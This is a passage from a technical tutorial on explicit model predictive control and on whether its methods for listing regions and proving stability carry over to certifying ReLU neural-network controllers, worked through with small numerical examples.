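# Lessons from explicit model predictive control for certifying learned controllers

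## What is explicit model predictive control, and what does it mean to certify a controller?

Explicit model predictive control (explicit MPC) is a method of automatic control in which a computer solves an optimisation problem in advance for every condition the machine could be in and stores the answers as a finite table of simple formulas. While the machine runs, its processor only looks up the right formula and evaluates it. Because the table is finite, engineers can inspect all of it before the machine runs, use it to prove how the machine will behave, and work out how much memory and time the controller needs.

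Some controllers are now trained neural networks instead of tables. A network is stored as weights, but networks of one common kind have the same mathematical form as the table, with finitely many regions and a simple formula on each. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the checks that work on explicit MPC also work on such networks, and up to what size.

### Plants, feedback and constraints

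The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as a chemical reactor, a quadcopter or a spacecraft. Engineers design the controller using a mathematical model of the plant. The *state*, x, is a list of numbers that describes the plant's current condition, such as its positions and speeds. The *command*, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as a valve opening or a thrust. A linear model predicts the next state, x⁺, as x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices.

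A feedback controller, or policy, is a rule that turns the current state into a command. When the state cannot be measured directly, the rule uses sensor measurements instead. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), defines a controller to cover both cases. The plant and its controller together form the *closed loop*, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. Nearly every property worth proving is a property of this loop, because a controller that stabilises one plant can destabilise another.

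Real plants also have *constraints*. A motor has a maximum torque, and a spacecraft approaching a docking port has to stay inside a corridor.

### One optimisation at every step, or all of them in advance

Model predictive control (MPC) picks its commands by looking ahead. At each step it takes the current state as x(0) and solves this problem:

minimise x(N)ᵀP x(N) + Σ [x(k)ᵀQ x(k) + u(k)ᵀR u(k)], summed over k = 0, …, N − 1,

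subject to x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with every state and command inside its limits and the last state x(N) inside a chosen set around the target.

The horizon N is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The target is the zero state. The designer uses the matrices Q, R and P to set the penalties for being away from the target, for using effort, and for ending the plan away from the target. The solution is a plan of N commands, but the controller applies only the first. It then measures the new state and solves the problem again over a horizon shifted by one step, as Bemporad (2015) explains in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*. This repetition provides feedback, because if a gust of wind disrupts the plan, the next plan starts from the plant's new state.

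With a linear model, linear limits and squared costs, the problem is a quadratic program, a well-understood class with good solvers. The solver still has to finish within every sampling period, so MPC was traditionally used for slow systems such as chemical processes, as Karg and Lucia (2018) note in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*. A small drone may need a new command every few milliseconds from a very modest processor.

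Explicit MPC starts from the observation that, with a fixed model, fixed limits and a fixed target, only the current state changes from one step to the next. One can therefore treat the state as a parameter and solve the quadratic program for all its values at once, a technique called multiparametric quadratic programming. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, gave an algorithm for doing so and showed what the answer looks like. The same four authors had presented the idea at a conference in 2000, in *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*. The control law is continuous, and it has the form

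u = Kᵢx + gᵢ whenever x lies in region i, for i = 1, …, M.

Each region is a polyhedron, a set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. Engineers call the control law *piecewise affine* because it uses an affine formula, meaning a linear one plus a constant, in each region. The regions are called *critical regions*. The optimal plan reaches the same limits everywhere within a critical region, so one formula works for the whole region.

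Bemporad points out that, for any state, the table returns exactly the command that the online solver would have returned. The table therefore has whatever stability properties the online controller had.

### A plant with one state

A small example shows all the parts. The plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with the command u limited to between −1 and 1. Without control, the state grows by 20% at every step. The controller predicts one step ahead and chooses u to minimise (x⁺)² + u².

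Substituting the model gives the cost (1.2x + u)² + u², a parabola in u with its lowest point at u = −0.6x. From x = 1 the best command is −0.6, which leads to the state 0.6 at a cost of 0.72. Doing nothing would cost 1.44, and pushing at full strength 1.04. Once x is further from zero than 5/3, the lowest point of the parabola lies outside the limits, and the best permitted command is the nearer limit. The whole explicit MPC law is then a table of three regions:

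| Region | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| x below −5/3 | u = 1 | 1.2x + 1 |
| x from −5/3 to 5/3 | u = −0.6x | 0.6x |
| x above 5/3 | u = −1 | 1.2x − 1 |

Starting from x = 2, the controller applies −1 and the state moves to 1.4. This value falls in the middle row, and the state then moves to 0.84, 0.504 and on toward zero.

### Learned controllers

A *learned controller* is a control rule whose parameters come from training. The two main training methods are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, an engineer runs an existing controller, often an MPC, on many states, records its commands, and fits a network to the state-command pairs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward.

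Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, resemble explicit MPC. The function ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer of a ReLU network computes affine functions of the previous layer's outputs and applies ReLU to every result. After several such layers, a final affine function produces the command. Each neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, passing its value along unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network computes a single affine function of its input. The set of all inputs that turn on the same neurons is an *activation region*, and a ReLU network is piecewise affine over its activation regions.

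The law of the example fits into two neurons:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.6x + 1) + ReLU(0.6x − 1).

When x is below −5/3, both neurons are off and the command is 1. Between −5/3 and 5/3, only the first neuron is on, so the command is 1 − (0.6x + 1) = −0.6x. Above 5/3, both are on, the terms in x cancel, and the command is −1. These three activation regions coincide with the three critical regions. By Karg and Lucia's counting rules, the table stores ten numbers and the network stores seven.

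Those weights come from algebra. Training would more likely produce weights close to them, such as 0.58 in place of 0.6. The network's command would then be off by at most 1/30, at x = ±5/3. That 1/30 is the network's *worst-case approximation error*, the largest difference between its command and that of the controller it imitates, over all states considered. The exact law has a *Lipschitz constant* of 0.6, meaning that its command changes by at most 0.6 per unit change of the state.

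Engineers accept such errors because the exact controller may be too slow. Schoellig and colleagues say the main practical reasons to imitate an MPC are faster evaluation and a constant run time. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) gives an example with hardware tests, in which the tool needs a command every millisecond. The exact MPC consistently missed that deadline, but the network ran in real time.

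Memory is another reason to approximate MPC with a neural network. The number of critical regions in explicit MPC grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of commands and the number of constraints (Li and You, 2026, *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*), so both the offline computation and the storage soon become intractable. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) cites this as one reason for the many attempts at neural imitation. The storage of a network with layers of fixed width grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

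The 2002 result covers linear models. With a nonlinear model, the optimisation is no longer a quadratic program and in general has no exact finite table. In *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Pillitteri and Bemporad (2026) trained a network to supply the cost terms of a small quadratic program that replaces the full nonlinear problem. On a three-link robot arm, this method ran orders of magnitude faster than the nonlinear solver, with comparable tracking.

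For some tasks, nobody has a tractable optimisation problem to imitate, because the dynamics are unknown or the controller has to work from camera images. Reinforcement learning can still produce a policy for these tasks. Schoellig and colleagues say its model-free form, which builds no model of the plant, needs extremely large amounts of data and provides no safety guarantee of its own.

Accounts of how much of this has reached real machines differ in emphasis. Li and You list networks used in place of MPC on signal processors, programmable chips and ARM processors, in power converters, drones and robot arms. Schoellig and colleagues review much the same field and find only a few hardware applications, despite great theoretical effort.

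### Three meanings of "certify"

Certifying a controller may mean proving something about its behaviour, bounding its computing needs, or giving it official permission. A controller can have any one of these without the others.

A proof about a controller's behaviour applies to the modelled closed loop. It usually relies on a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply that the loop behaves as required. To show that the state converges to the target, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a positive function of the state, comparable to stored energy, that falls at every step. In the middle region of the example, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it to 0.36 of its previous value.

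A state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as Schoellig and colleagues stress. Suppose the example plant must keep x between −10 and 10. At x = 9 the constraint holds, but even the strongest permitted command, −1, leads to 9.8 and then to 10.76. Safety therefore requires an *invariant set* that lies within the constraints, meaning a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The interval from −5/3 to 5/3 is one, because every state in it shrinks towards zero. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the target. It cannot contain 9, although the controller's command there is optimal for its one-step problem.

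Simulation does not replace such a proof. Silva and Silvestre (2026), in *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, observe that random trials visit only some of the reachable states, so even a set of trials with no violations does not certify the controller. Their method covers every starting state in a given set and every sequence of disturbances up to a given size, but only for a linear model of the motion. Over one sampling period, the model's error is 0.31 metres when the spacecraft are 2 kilometres apart and 115 metres at 100 kilometres, so they limit the method to the close-range phase.

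Silva and Silvestre treat the bound on computing needs as a separate problem. The stored law has to fit in the flight processor's memory, and each evaluation has to finish within the sampling period. With a horizon of 51 steps, their table occupies 10.5 megabytes and takes under 300 nanoseconds to evaluate, so the usual complaint that explicit MPC tables are too large does not hold for every plant. Engineers can calculate the exact maximum number of operations an evaluation needs before the table is run.

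Online solvers can come close to the same assurance. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) uses the fact that the parameters, which include the state, can be divided into finitely many regions, within each of which certain solvers take a constant number of iterations. An engineer can compute the count for every region, then time one sample from each on the target processor and take the slowest. This proves the iteration count, but the time in seconds still relies on measurement. Neither kind of bound shows that the commands are good. A controller that always outputs zero needs almost no memory or computation, but with it the example plant diverges from every starting state except zero.

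Official permission comes from a regulator. In civil aviation, for instance, a public authority decides whether an aircraft and its flight software may enter service. It assesses the whole product, using evidence about requirements, development, testing and hardware. Proofs and timing bounds can be part of that evidence, but the authority still makes the decision. When Silva and Silvestre call their controller "certifiable", they mean that it fits on board and that properties of its modelled behaviour can be proved.

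### Three practices to carry over

With explicit MPC, engineers reach the proof and the bound through three practices, and each has an apparent counterpart for a ReLU network.

- **Listing the regions.** The table of critical regions is complete, so no state escapes inspection. For a network the corresponding list is that of its activation regions. Where the list is too long to write out, a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables, can search the regions without listing them.
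- **Proving stability.** On each region the closed loop of a linear plant follows a single affine formula, so engineers can check region by region that a Lyapunov function falls. The same holds when the formula comes from a network.
- **Limiting complexity.** Designers of explicit MPC shorten horizons, merge regions and arrange the table as a search tree until it fits the processor. With a network they fix the number of layers and neurons before training starts, which settles its memory and its arithmetic but leaves open how many regions a proof will have to cover.

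## How does explicit MPC list its regions and prove stability from the list?

An engineer finds a critical region by guessing which limits the optimal plan reaches, solving the optimisation as if the guess were right, and then working out the states for which it is right. Repeating this for every possible guess gives the complete table, which contains the formulas used to prove stability.

### From active constraints to a region

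The MPC problem contains predicted states as well as commands, but the model determines the predictions from the commands. Substituting them out leaves only the plan z, the stacked list of all N commands, as an unknown:

minimise ½ zᵀHz + (Fx)ᵀz, subject to Gz ≤ w + Sx.

The state x is the parameter. The matrices H, F, G and S and the vector w follow from the model, the penalties and the limits. Each row of Gz ≤ w + Sx is one constraint, and a constraint is *active* when the plan meets it with equality.

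A plan is optimal exactly when every constraint has a number λ, its *multiplier*, such that four conditions hold:

- The plan respects every constraint.
- No multiplier is negative.
- The slope of the cost and the push of the constraints balance: Hz + Fx + Gᵀλ = 0.
- Every inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Each limit's multiplier measures how fast the cost would fall if the designer relaxed that limit slightly. A negative multiplier would mean that moving the plan away from the limit could lower the cost, so the limit should not have been active.

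Only the fourth condition makes the problem hard, because it requires a yes-or-no choice for each constraint. Once we make those choices, everything else is linear. *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Schaller, Arnström and colleagues, 2025) derives the region this way, in essentially the following steps.

1. Choose a set of constraints to be active. Write G_A, w_A and S_A for their rows, turn them into equations, G_A z = w_A + S_A x, and set all other multipliers to zero.
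2. Solve for the plan and the multipliers. The balance condition gives z = −H⁻¹(Fx + G_Aᵀλ_A). Putting this into the equations gives λ_A = −(G_A H⁻¹G_Aᵀ)⁻¹[w_A + (S_A + G_A H⁻¹F)x]. Both are affine functions of x.
3. Impose the two conditions that remain. The multipliers λ_A must not be negative, and the plan must respect the constraints left out of the set. Since λ_A and z are affine in x, these are linear inequalities in x, and together they bound a polyhedron.

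That polyhedron is the critical region. The rows of z for the first command give the Kᵢ and gᵢ in the table. If no state satisfies the inequalities, the guess is wrong for every state and the engineer drops it.

In the one-state example the plan is the single number u. Expanding its cost, (1.2x + u)² + u², gives H = 4 and F = 2.4. There are two constraints and so four possible guesses:

| Assumed active | Command | Multiplier | States where it is optimal |
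|---|---|---|---|
| neither limit | −0.6x | none | −5/3 ≤ x ≤ 5/3 |
| u ≤ 1 | 1 | −4 − 2.4x | x ≤ −5/3 |
| u ≥ −1 | −1 | −4 + 2.4x | x ≥ 5/3 |
| both limits | impossible | none | none |

The bounds on x in the top row come from requiring −0.6x to stay within the limits, and those in the next two rows come from the sign of the multiplier. Neighbouring rows give the same command where they meet, so at x = 5/3 both formulas give −1. Schaller and colleagues note that this continuity holds for every such table and gives some protection against numerical error, since a program that picks the wrong side of a border still returns nearly the right command.

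Step 2 needs the inverse of G_A H⁻¹G_Aᵀ, which exists only if the active rows are linearly independent. *Region-free explicit model predictive control for linear systems on Hilbert spaces* (Kurula, Humaloja and Dubljevic, 2022) uses a pseudoinverse to prove that the plan is affine in x even without independence. Without independence, however, the multipliers may not be unique, which complicates listing the regions by program.

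### How many guesses there are

With m constraints there are 2ᵐ sets to try. A command cannot be at its upper and lower limits at once, so a single bounded command has only three possibilities at each step of the horizon: upper limit, lower limit or neither. Ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidate sets.

Usually, few of the candidates are optimal anywhere. If the example controller looks two steps ahead, with the same weights at each step, it has nine candidates but only five regions. The boundaries are at about ±1.32, beyond which the first command is at its limit, and ±2.22, beyond which both are. The other four candidates are eliminated because a plan that holds back now and pushes at full strength later is never optimal. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger example, a two-state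 plant with one command and a ten-step horizon. Both states and the command have limits, so the same crude count gives 3³⁰ candidates, about 200 trillion, but the control law has only 261 pieces.

The fraction is not always this small. Schaller and colleagues found 63 regions out of 3⁵ = 243 candidates for an MPC problem with six states, one command and five steps. With the same software, they found 127 regions out of a possible 128 for a financial portfolio problem with seven assets, in which each holding must be zero or more. The number of regions can therefore come close to the exponential bound, and finding out how far below it a given controller falls requires a computation.

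### Three ways to find the regions

The oldest methods move through the state space from region to region. A program starts inside one region, computes the region's facets (the flat pieces of its boundary), steps a short way across each facet and solves the optimisation problem there. The solution gives the active set of the neighbouring region, and the program continues until it has crossed every facet. *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver* (Arnström and Axehill, 2024) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Computing points on facets is numerically unreliable and gets less reliable as the number of states grows, and the most efficient versions assume that each facet borders exactly one neighbour, which is not always true.

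Other methods ignore geometry and search the active sets directly, pruning those they can rule out. Gupta, Bhartiya and Nataraj introduced this approach in 2011. If no plan can meet a group of constraints with equality, no plan can meet a larger group that contains it, so the program discards the larger groups without checking them. Adding rows to a linearly dependent group leaves it dependent, so the program can discard those larger groups too. For the ten-step command, discarding every set that contains both limits of the same step already cuts the number of sets from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 to the 59,049 counted above.

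Such a search can also use the structure of MPC problems. Mönnigmann (2018), in *On the structure of the set of active sets*, proved that every active set for a horizon of N + 1 steps consists of an active set for N steps with the constraints of one more step placed in front. This holds because the tail of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state where it begins. Five sets are optimal somewhere in the two-step example, so its three-step version needs only 3 × 5 = 15 candidates instead of 27. Lengthening the horizon can remove polytopes from the partition and create others, so the regions for different horizons have no such simple relation.

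Arnström and Axehill's method treats active sets as nodes in a graph and links two sets when they differ by one constraint. The program starts its queue with a set that is optimal at some state, which an ordinary solver can find. For each set in the queue, it forms the region by the three steps above and checks whether the region contains any state. If it does, the program records the set and queues every set it can reach by adding or removing one constraint. If the active rows are linearly dependent, it tries only removals. The search ends when the queue is empty.

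This search finds every region only if the network is connected. Arnström and Axehill proved that it is, as long as the search can pass through flat regions, which have no volume. An earlier connected-graph method, published by Oberdieck, Diangelakis and Pistikopoulos in 2017, assumed that constraints are never *weakly active* (active with a multiplier of zero), but such constraints do occur.

The newer method is also much faster. It computes no facets, and its test for an empty region has only as many unknowns as there are parameters. Schaller and colleagues' six-state problem with ten constraints therefore needs 6 unknowns, compared with 27 for one earlier method that detects weakly active constraints. Arnström and Axehill tested their solver, PDAQP, on a standard collection of 100 problems, stopping any solver after 100 seconds, and found it about a hundred times faster than two established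 packages, MPT and POP. PDAQP is now part of CVXPYgen, Schaller and colleagues' open-source tool, which turns a short description of an optimisation problem into C code for the finished table. PDAQP accepts at most 1,024 inequality constraints, and it stops with a warning when the number of regions passes a set limit.

### Gaps, overlaps and the check for coverage

The list can support a proof only if it is complete. If a region is missing, the table has no command for the states in that region, and the proof does not cover them.

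Missing and duplicated regions both come from *degeneracy*, which occurs when active constraints are linearly dependent or weakly active. For instance, if an engineer enters the example's upper limit twice, as u ≤ 1 and as 2u ≤ 2, taking either copy as the only active constraint gives the command 1 for all x ≤ −5/3, so the list contains the same region twice. The duplicate makes the table larger but doesn't change the command, because the optimal plan is unique and overlapping entries must agree on it. Arnström and Axehill discard every set of active constraints with linearly dependent rows, since the remaining sets are enough to cover the states.

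Gaps are more serious. If one facet borders on two neighbours, a program that crosses it at a single point finds only one of them. A program that changes one constraint at a time can miss a region that differs from all its neighbours by two constraints. Mönnigmann describes another cause, in problems that require the plan to end inside a chosen set around the target. The best plan may end on the edge of that set for a full-dimensional region of starting states. Treating the edge as negligible then leaves a full-dimensional gap in the table.

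Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, measured how large the gaps can be. Their search only adds constraints to a set, one at a time. After it finishes, a second program tests a point just beyond each facet of every region. The point must lie in another region or outside the set of states for which the problem has a solution. If neither is true, the program solves the optimisation at that point, adds the missing region and repeats the check until it finds no more gaps.

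On the main example, the check crossed 63,351 facets of 7,819 regions in 26 seconds and found no missing regions. On ten randomly generated plants, chosen to be demanding, it found missing regions every time. It added more than 5% to the table for six of them, and 45.8% in the worst case, a plant with only four states and two commands. For that plant, the first search had found little more than two thirds of the regions.

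Mihai and colleagues conclude that no enumeration scheme is immune to degeneracy in general. This seems to conflict with Arnström and Axehill's theorem, but the theorem concerns exact arithmetic, whereas any program uses a numerical tolerance to decide whether a very thin region is empty. Even on the well-behaved example, MPT found 7,814 regions where the other programs found 7,819, a difference Mihai and colleagues attribute to tolerances. Their comparison did not include PDAQP. The facet check can miss gaps, because testing a point beyond one part of a facet gives no information about a gap beyond another part. It still takes much less computation than MPT needed to find the regions, and it works on a table from any source.

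### Measured growth

The main example of Mihai and colleagues has four states and two commands, all of them bounded. Their program produced these counts:

| Horizon | Candidates examined | Regions found | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24,624 | 365 | 1.48% |
| 8 | 100,896 | 1,157 | 1.15% |
| 10 | 269,838 | 2,521 | 0.93% |
| 12 | 560,020 | 4,415 | 0.79% |
| 15 | 1,228,352 | 7,819 | 0.64% |

Nearly all the computation goes to candidate regions that turn out to be empty. With eight processor threads, the fastest version of the program took 0.4 seconds at a horizon of 6 and 17 seconds at a horizon of 15. MPT took 134 seconds at the longer horizon.

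The number of regions grows more slowly than exponentially here. It rose by a factor of 1.87 when the horizon went from 6 steps to 7, but by a factor of only 1.17 from 14 to 15. Mönnigmann showed that, with a suitable terminal cost, a plan that ends strictly inside the terminal set stays optimal for every longer horizon, so its region stops changing. Mihai and colleagues use a different terminal cost, so this result does not directly apply to their example, but a similar effect may explain the slowing growth.

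The size of the plant is a poor guide to the size of the table. Three of the random plants also had four states, two commands and a horizon of 15, and their tables had 16,101, 18,016 and 51,577 regions. A plant with five states had 19,761 regions at a horizon of only 4. The number of regions also depends on the dynamics, the penalties and the limits, and an engineer cannot tell beforehand what it will be.

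Some methods avoid storing the full list of regions, but they have drawbacks. Kurula and colleagues use a "region-free" controller that works out the active set at each step and stores no regions, which leaves none to inspect. Jiang, Oravec and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control*, split a large problem into small ones, store a table for each, and combine the answers in a fixed number of rounds. Their simulations include plants with hundreds of states. The commands are no longer optimal, but they can still guarantee stability and bound the resulting loss.

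### Stability by design: the optimal cost as a Lyapunov function

The basic finite-horizon formulation of MPC does not guarantee a stable loop, even when every plan is optimal, because each plan covers only N steps and the controller discards it after one. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, lists three remedies: adding conditions at the end of the plan, making the horizon long enough for plants that meet certain controllability conditions, or analysing the finished controller. Löfberg also proves that the third cannot always succeed, since no algorithm correctly decides global asymptotic stability for every linear MPC.

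Conditions at the end of the plan are the standard choice. They concern two parts of the MPC problem: the *terminal set*, in which x(N) must lie, and the *terminal cost*, x(N)ᵀPx(N). Somewhere in the background there has to be a simple control rule μ, which the machine need never use, with two properties inside the terminal set:

- Following μ respects all limits and keeps the state in the terminal set.
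- Each step under μ reduces the terminal cost by at least the running cost of that step, xᵀQx + μ(x)ᵀRμ(x).

The first property gives *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at the next step too. Suppose the current plan is u(0), …, u(N−1), ending in the terminal set. The controller applies u(0), and the plant moves to the predicted state x(1). The unused commands u(1), …, u(N−1), followed by one command from μ, form a valid plan from x(1), because the command from μ keeps the end of the plan in the terminal set. The solver may find a better plan.

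The second property makes the optimal cost fall. Let J(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. Compared with the old plan, the shifted plan saves the running cost of the step just taken. It adds one running cost at the far end and exchanges the old terminal cost for a new one, and by the second property these last two changes together cannot raise the total. The best plan from the new state costs no more than the shifted one, so

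J(x(1)) ≤ J(x(0)) − x(0)ᵀQx(0) − u(0)ᵀRu(0).

J is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step, so it is a Lyapunov function and the loop converges from every state for which the optimisation has a solution. Jiang and colleagues state the conditions in essentially this form and note that generic methods exist for constructing both ingredients.

Mönnigmann's paper uses a common pair. The rule μ is the best controller for the plant without limits, P comes from that controller's Riccati equation, and the terminal set contains all states from which μ never violates a limit. For the example plant, with running cost x² + u², this gives P ≈ 1.95, the rule u ≈ −0.79x and the terminal set |x| ≤ 1.26.

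The guarantee covers only states that can reach the terminal set within the horizon. With the command limited to ±1, a one-step plan can reach it from |x| ≤ 1.88, a five-step plan from |x| ≤ 3.50 and a ten-step plan from |x| ≤ 4.40. A longer horizon therefore enlarges the certified set but also increases the number of regions.

The three-region table in the running example has no terminal set, and its terminal cost of x² fails the second condition. For any command, the running cost plus the next terminal cost is at least 1.72x², but the condition requires it to be at most x². The argument therefore can't show that this controller is stable. The closed loop may still be stable, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but we have to prove that from the table.

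### Stability from the table: the running example

The three-region table gives the next state for each row, so we can check a candidate Lyapunov function row by row. We use V(x) = |x|, the distance from the target.

- For x between −5/3 and 5/3 the next state is 0.6x. V falls to 60% of its value at every step, for every x except zero.
- For x above 5/3 the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is greater than 1 and so positive. V falls when 1.2x − 1 < x, which means when x < 5.
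- For x below −5/3 the next state is 1.2x + 1, and by symmetry V falls when x > −5.

V therefore falls in all three regions exactly when |x| is below 5. For any c below 5, a state with |x| ≤ c moves to another state with |x| ≤ c, so the interval |x| ≤ c is an invariant set. Since V keeps falling, the state converges to zero.

At x = 5 the next state is 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the plant stays there. Beyond 5, the state's distance from 5 grows by 20% at each step. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states with |x| < 5. No other controller could enlarge it, because from 5 onward the plant's drift, 0.2x, is at least as large as the largest permitted command.

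Convergence can be slow near the edge. From x = 4.9, the gap of 0.1 to the point 5 also grows by 20% per step, so the state needs 20 steps to reach the middle region. In a ten-step simulation the state would hardly have begun to return, but three lines of algebra using the table prove that it converges.

When V is more complicated, a state where V falls may lie outside the region of attraction, because the next state might lie where V rises. The proof therefore covers only a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies entirely within the area where V falls. In the example, this set equals the true region of attraction, but in general it is smaller.

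### Piecewise quadratic functions and the count of transitions

With several states and hundreds of regions, nobody can guess V by eye. Engineers usually look first for a single quadratic function, xᵀPx, that falls in every region. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) recommends piecewise quadratic functions as the natural next step when no single one exists or when the certified set comes out too small. In the most general version every region i has its own quadratic function

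Vᵢ(x) = xᵀPᵢx + qᵢᵀx + rᵢ,

and a computer has to choose all the Pᵢ, qᵢ and rᵢ together.

The state can leave one region and land in another, so the program has to compare different formulas. In region i, the closed loop of a linear plant is x⁺ = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bgᵢ. For every pair of regions i and j, including i = j, the program must ensure that Vⱼ(x⁺) is less than Vᵢ(x) for all states x in region i whose successor x⁺ lies in region j. With 115 regions there are up to 115² = 13,225 such pairs, and with the 7,819 regions of Mihai and colleagues there would be up to about 61 million.

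Many pairs never occur. A standard solver can check whether any state in region i has its successor in region j, because the condition is a finite list of linear inequalities. In the running example, restricted to |x| < 5, five of the nine pairs are possible. The middle region leads only to itself, and each outer region leads to itself or to the middle.

For the pairs that remain, engineers write the conditions as *linear matrix inequalities*, which require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues and in which the unknown coefficients appear linearly. Good solvers exist for these, and any solution they find is a certificate. However, each condition has to hold only on one polyhedron of states, and the usual way of expressing that restriction is sufficient but not necessary. If the solver fails, the loop may be unstable, or it may be stable with a Lyapunov function of a different shape.

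*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) includes an example with an unstable plant that has two states, each limited to ±5, and one command limited to ±1. With a horizon of ten, MPT produced a table of 211 regions. A first check showed that the closed loop never leaves the area the table covers. The solver then found a piecewise quadratic Lyapunov function on these regions, which proves that the whole area belongs to the region of attraction. The function is discontinuous at the borders between regions, which is acceptable in discrete time as long as every possible step reduces its value.

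That controller also had a Riccati terminal cost and a matching terminal set, so the argument from the optimal cost already guaranteed its stability. The result shows that the search can succeed with up to 44,521 pairs, but not that it can certify controllers that other methods cannot. In practice, the search is useful for tables that do not meet the terminal conditions, because a designer left those conditions out to enlarge the set of permitted starting states or changed the table afterwards.

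One can also restrict the form of V to keep the search small. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses a quadratic function of the current state and its successor together:

V(x) = [x; x⁺]ᵀ P [x; x⁺].

Because x⁺ follows a different formula in each region, V has as many pieces as the closed loop, yet there is only one matrix to find. With two states, that matrix has 10 independent entries, while separate quadratics for 211 regions would have 211 × 6 = 1,266. Using a single matrix allows fewer candidate functions, so the search may miss a certificate that a search over the general form would have found.

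Optimisation can also replace the list. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) takes a Lyapunov candidate built from the controller's cost and solves two optimisation problems. One gives an upper bound on the candidate's initial value, and the other bounds its change over one step of the closed loop. If the bounds are good enough, the value shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step until it falls below a small threshold ε, so the proof guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target. The method applies to nonlinear plants and to solvers that stop before reaching the optimum, and in neither case is there an exact list of regions.

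### What the proof assumes

Both kinds of proof assume that the model predicts the plant exactly. In the argument from the optimal cost, the shifted plan is valid only because the plant reaches the exact state that the model predicted. In the argument from the table, every next state is calculated from the matrices A and B. Kurula and colleagues state a perfect prediction model as an ideal condition and simply assume that their controller is stabilising.

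The proofs also assume that the controller measures the state exactly, that no disturbance acts on the plant, and that the processor evaluates the formulas without rounding. The listed regions must cover the whole set that the proof certifies, so a gap like those Mihai and colleagues found invalidates the proof there.

A small error in the model can invalidate the certificate near the edge of the certified set. Suppose the real plant grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, while the controller keeps its table. In the middle region the next state is now 0.65x, and the loop still converges quickly. In the outer region the next state is 1.25x − 1, which is smaller than x only when x is below 4. A machine that starts at 4.5 therefore diverges, even though that state is inside the certified set.

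## Can the regions of a neural network be listed in the same way?

The regions of a ReLU network can be listed in much the same way if it has only a handful of inputs. A program can start at any state, work out the activation region around it, and cross into neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. The search closely resembles the one for explicit MPC, with switched-on neurons in place of active constraints. Programs have produced complete lists of up to about five million regions. But the number of regions grows very fast with the number of inputs, and a network with eight inputs and a single layer of 128 neurons has more than a trillion.

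### From an on/off pattern to a region

An *activation pattern* records, for every neuron, whether it is on or off. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has one input x and two layers of two neurons:

a = ReLU(3 − 1.5x), b = ReLU(2x − 2)

c = ReLU(1 − a + 0.5b), d = ReLU(2 − a − b)

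y = c − d

(The printed paper has the second layer's weights transposed. The weights above give the five pieces it states.)

To find the region around x = 1.1, we proceed as follows.

1. Run the network at that point and note the pattern. Neurons a, b and d are on, and c is off.
2. Replace every neuron that is on by its affine formula and every neuron that is off by zero, one layer at a time. This gives a = 3 − 1.5x and b = 2x − 2, then d = 1 − 0.5x, and finally y = −d = 0.5x − 1.
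3. Write down one inequality per neuron, which says that its input has the sign the pattern assumes. Neuron a requires x ≤ 2, b requires x ≥ 1, c requires x ≤ 1.2 and d requires x ≤ 2. Together they leave the interval from 1 to 1.2.

Repeating this elsewhere gives the whole table:

| States | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 2/3 | on | off | off | off | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | on | off | off | on | 1 − 1.5x |
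| 1 to 1.2 | on | on | off | on | 0.5x − 1 |
| 1.2 to 2 | on | on | on | on | 3x − 4 |
| x above 2 | off | on | on | off | x |

Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, but only five occur. With several inputs, the inequalities bound a polyhedron, as they do for a critical region.

The other steps also match almost one for one:

| | Explicit MPC | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no choice | which constraints are active | which neurons are on |
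| Affine formula | solve linear equations for the plan and the multipliers | multiply the layers' matrices |
| Inequalities | multipliers are not negative, other constraints hold | every neuron's input has the assumed sign |
| Number of choices | 2ᵐ for m constraints | 2ᴺ for N neurons |

The second row favours the network. Linearly dependent constraints can make the equations for the multipliers unsolvable, but multiplying matrices always works.

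### Crossing from region to region

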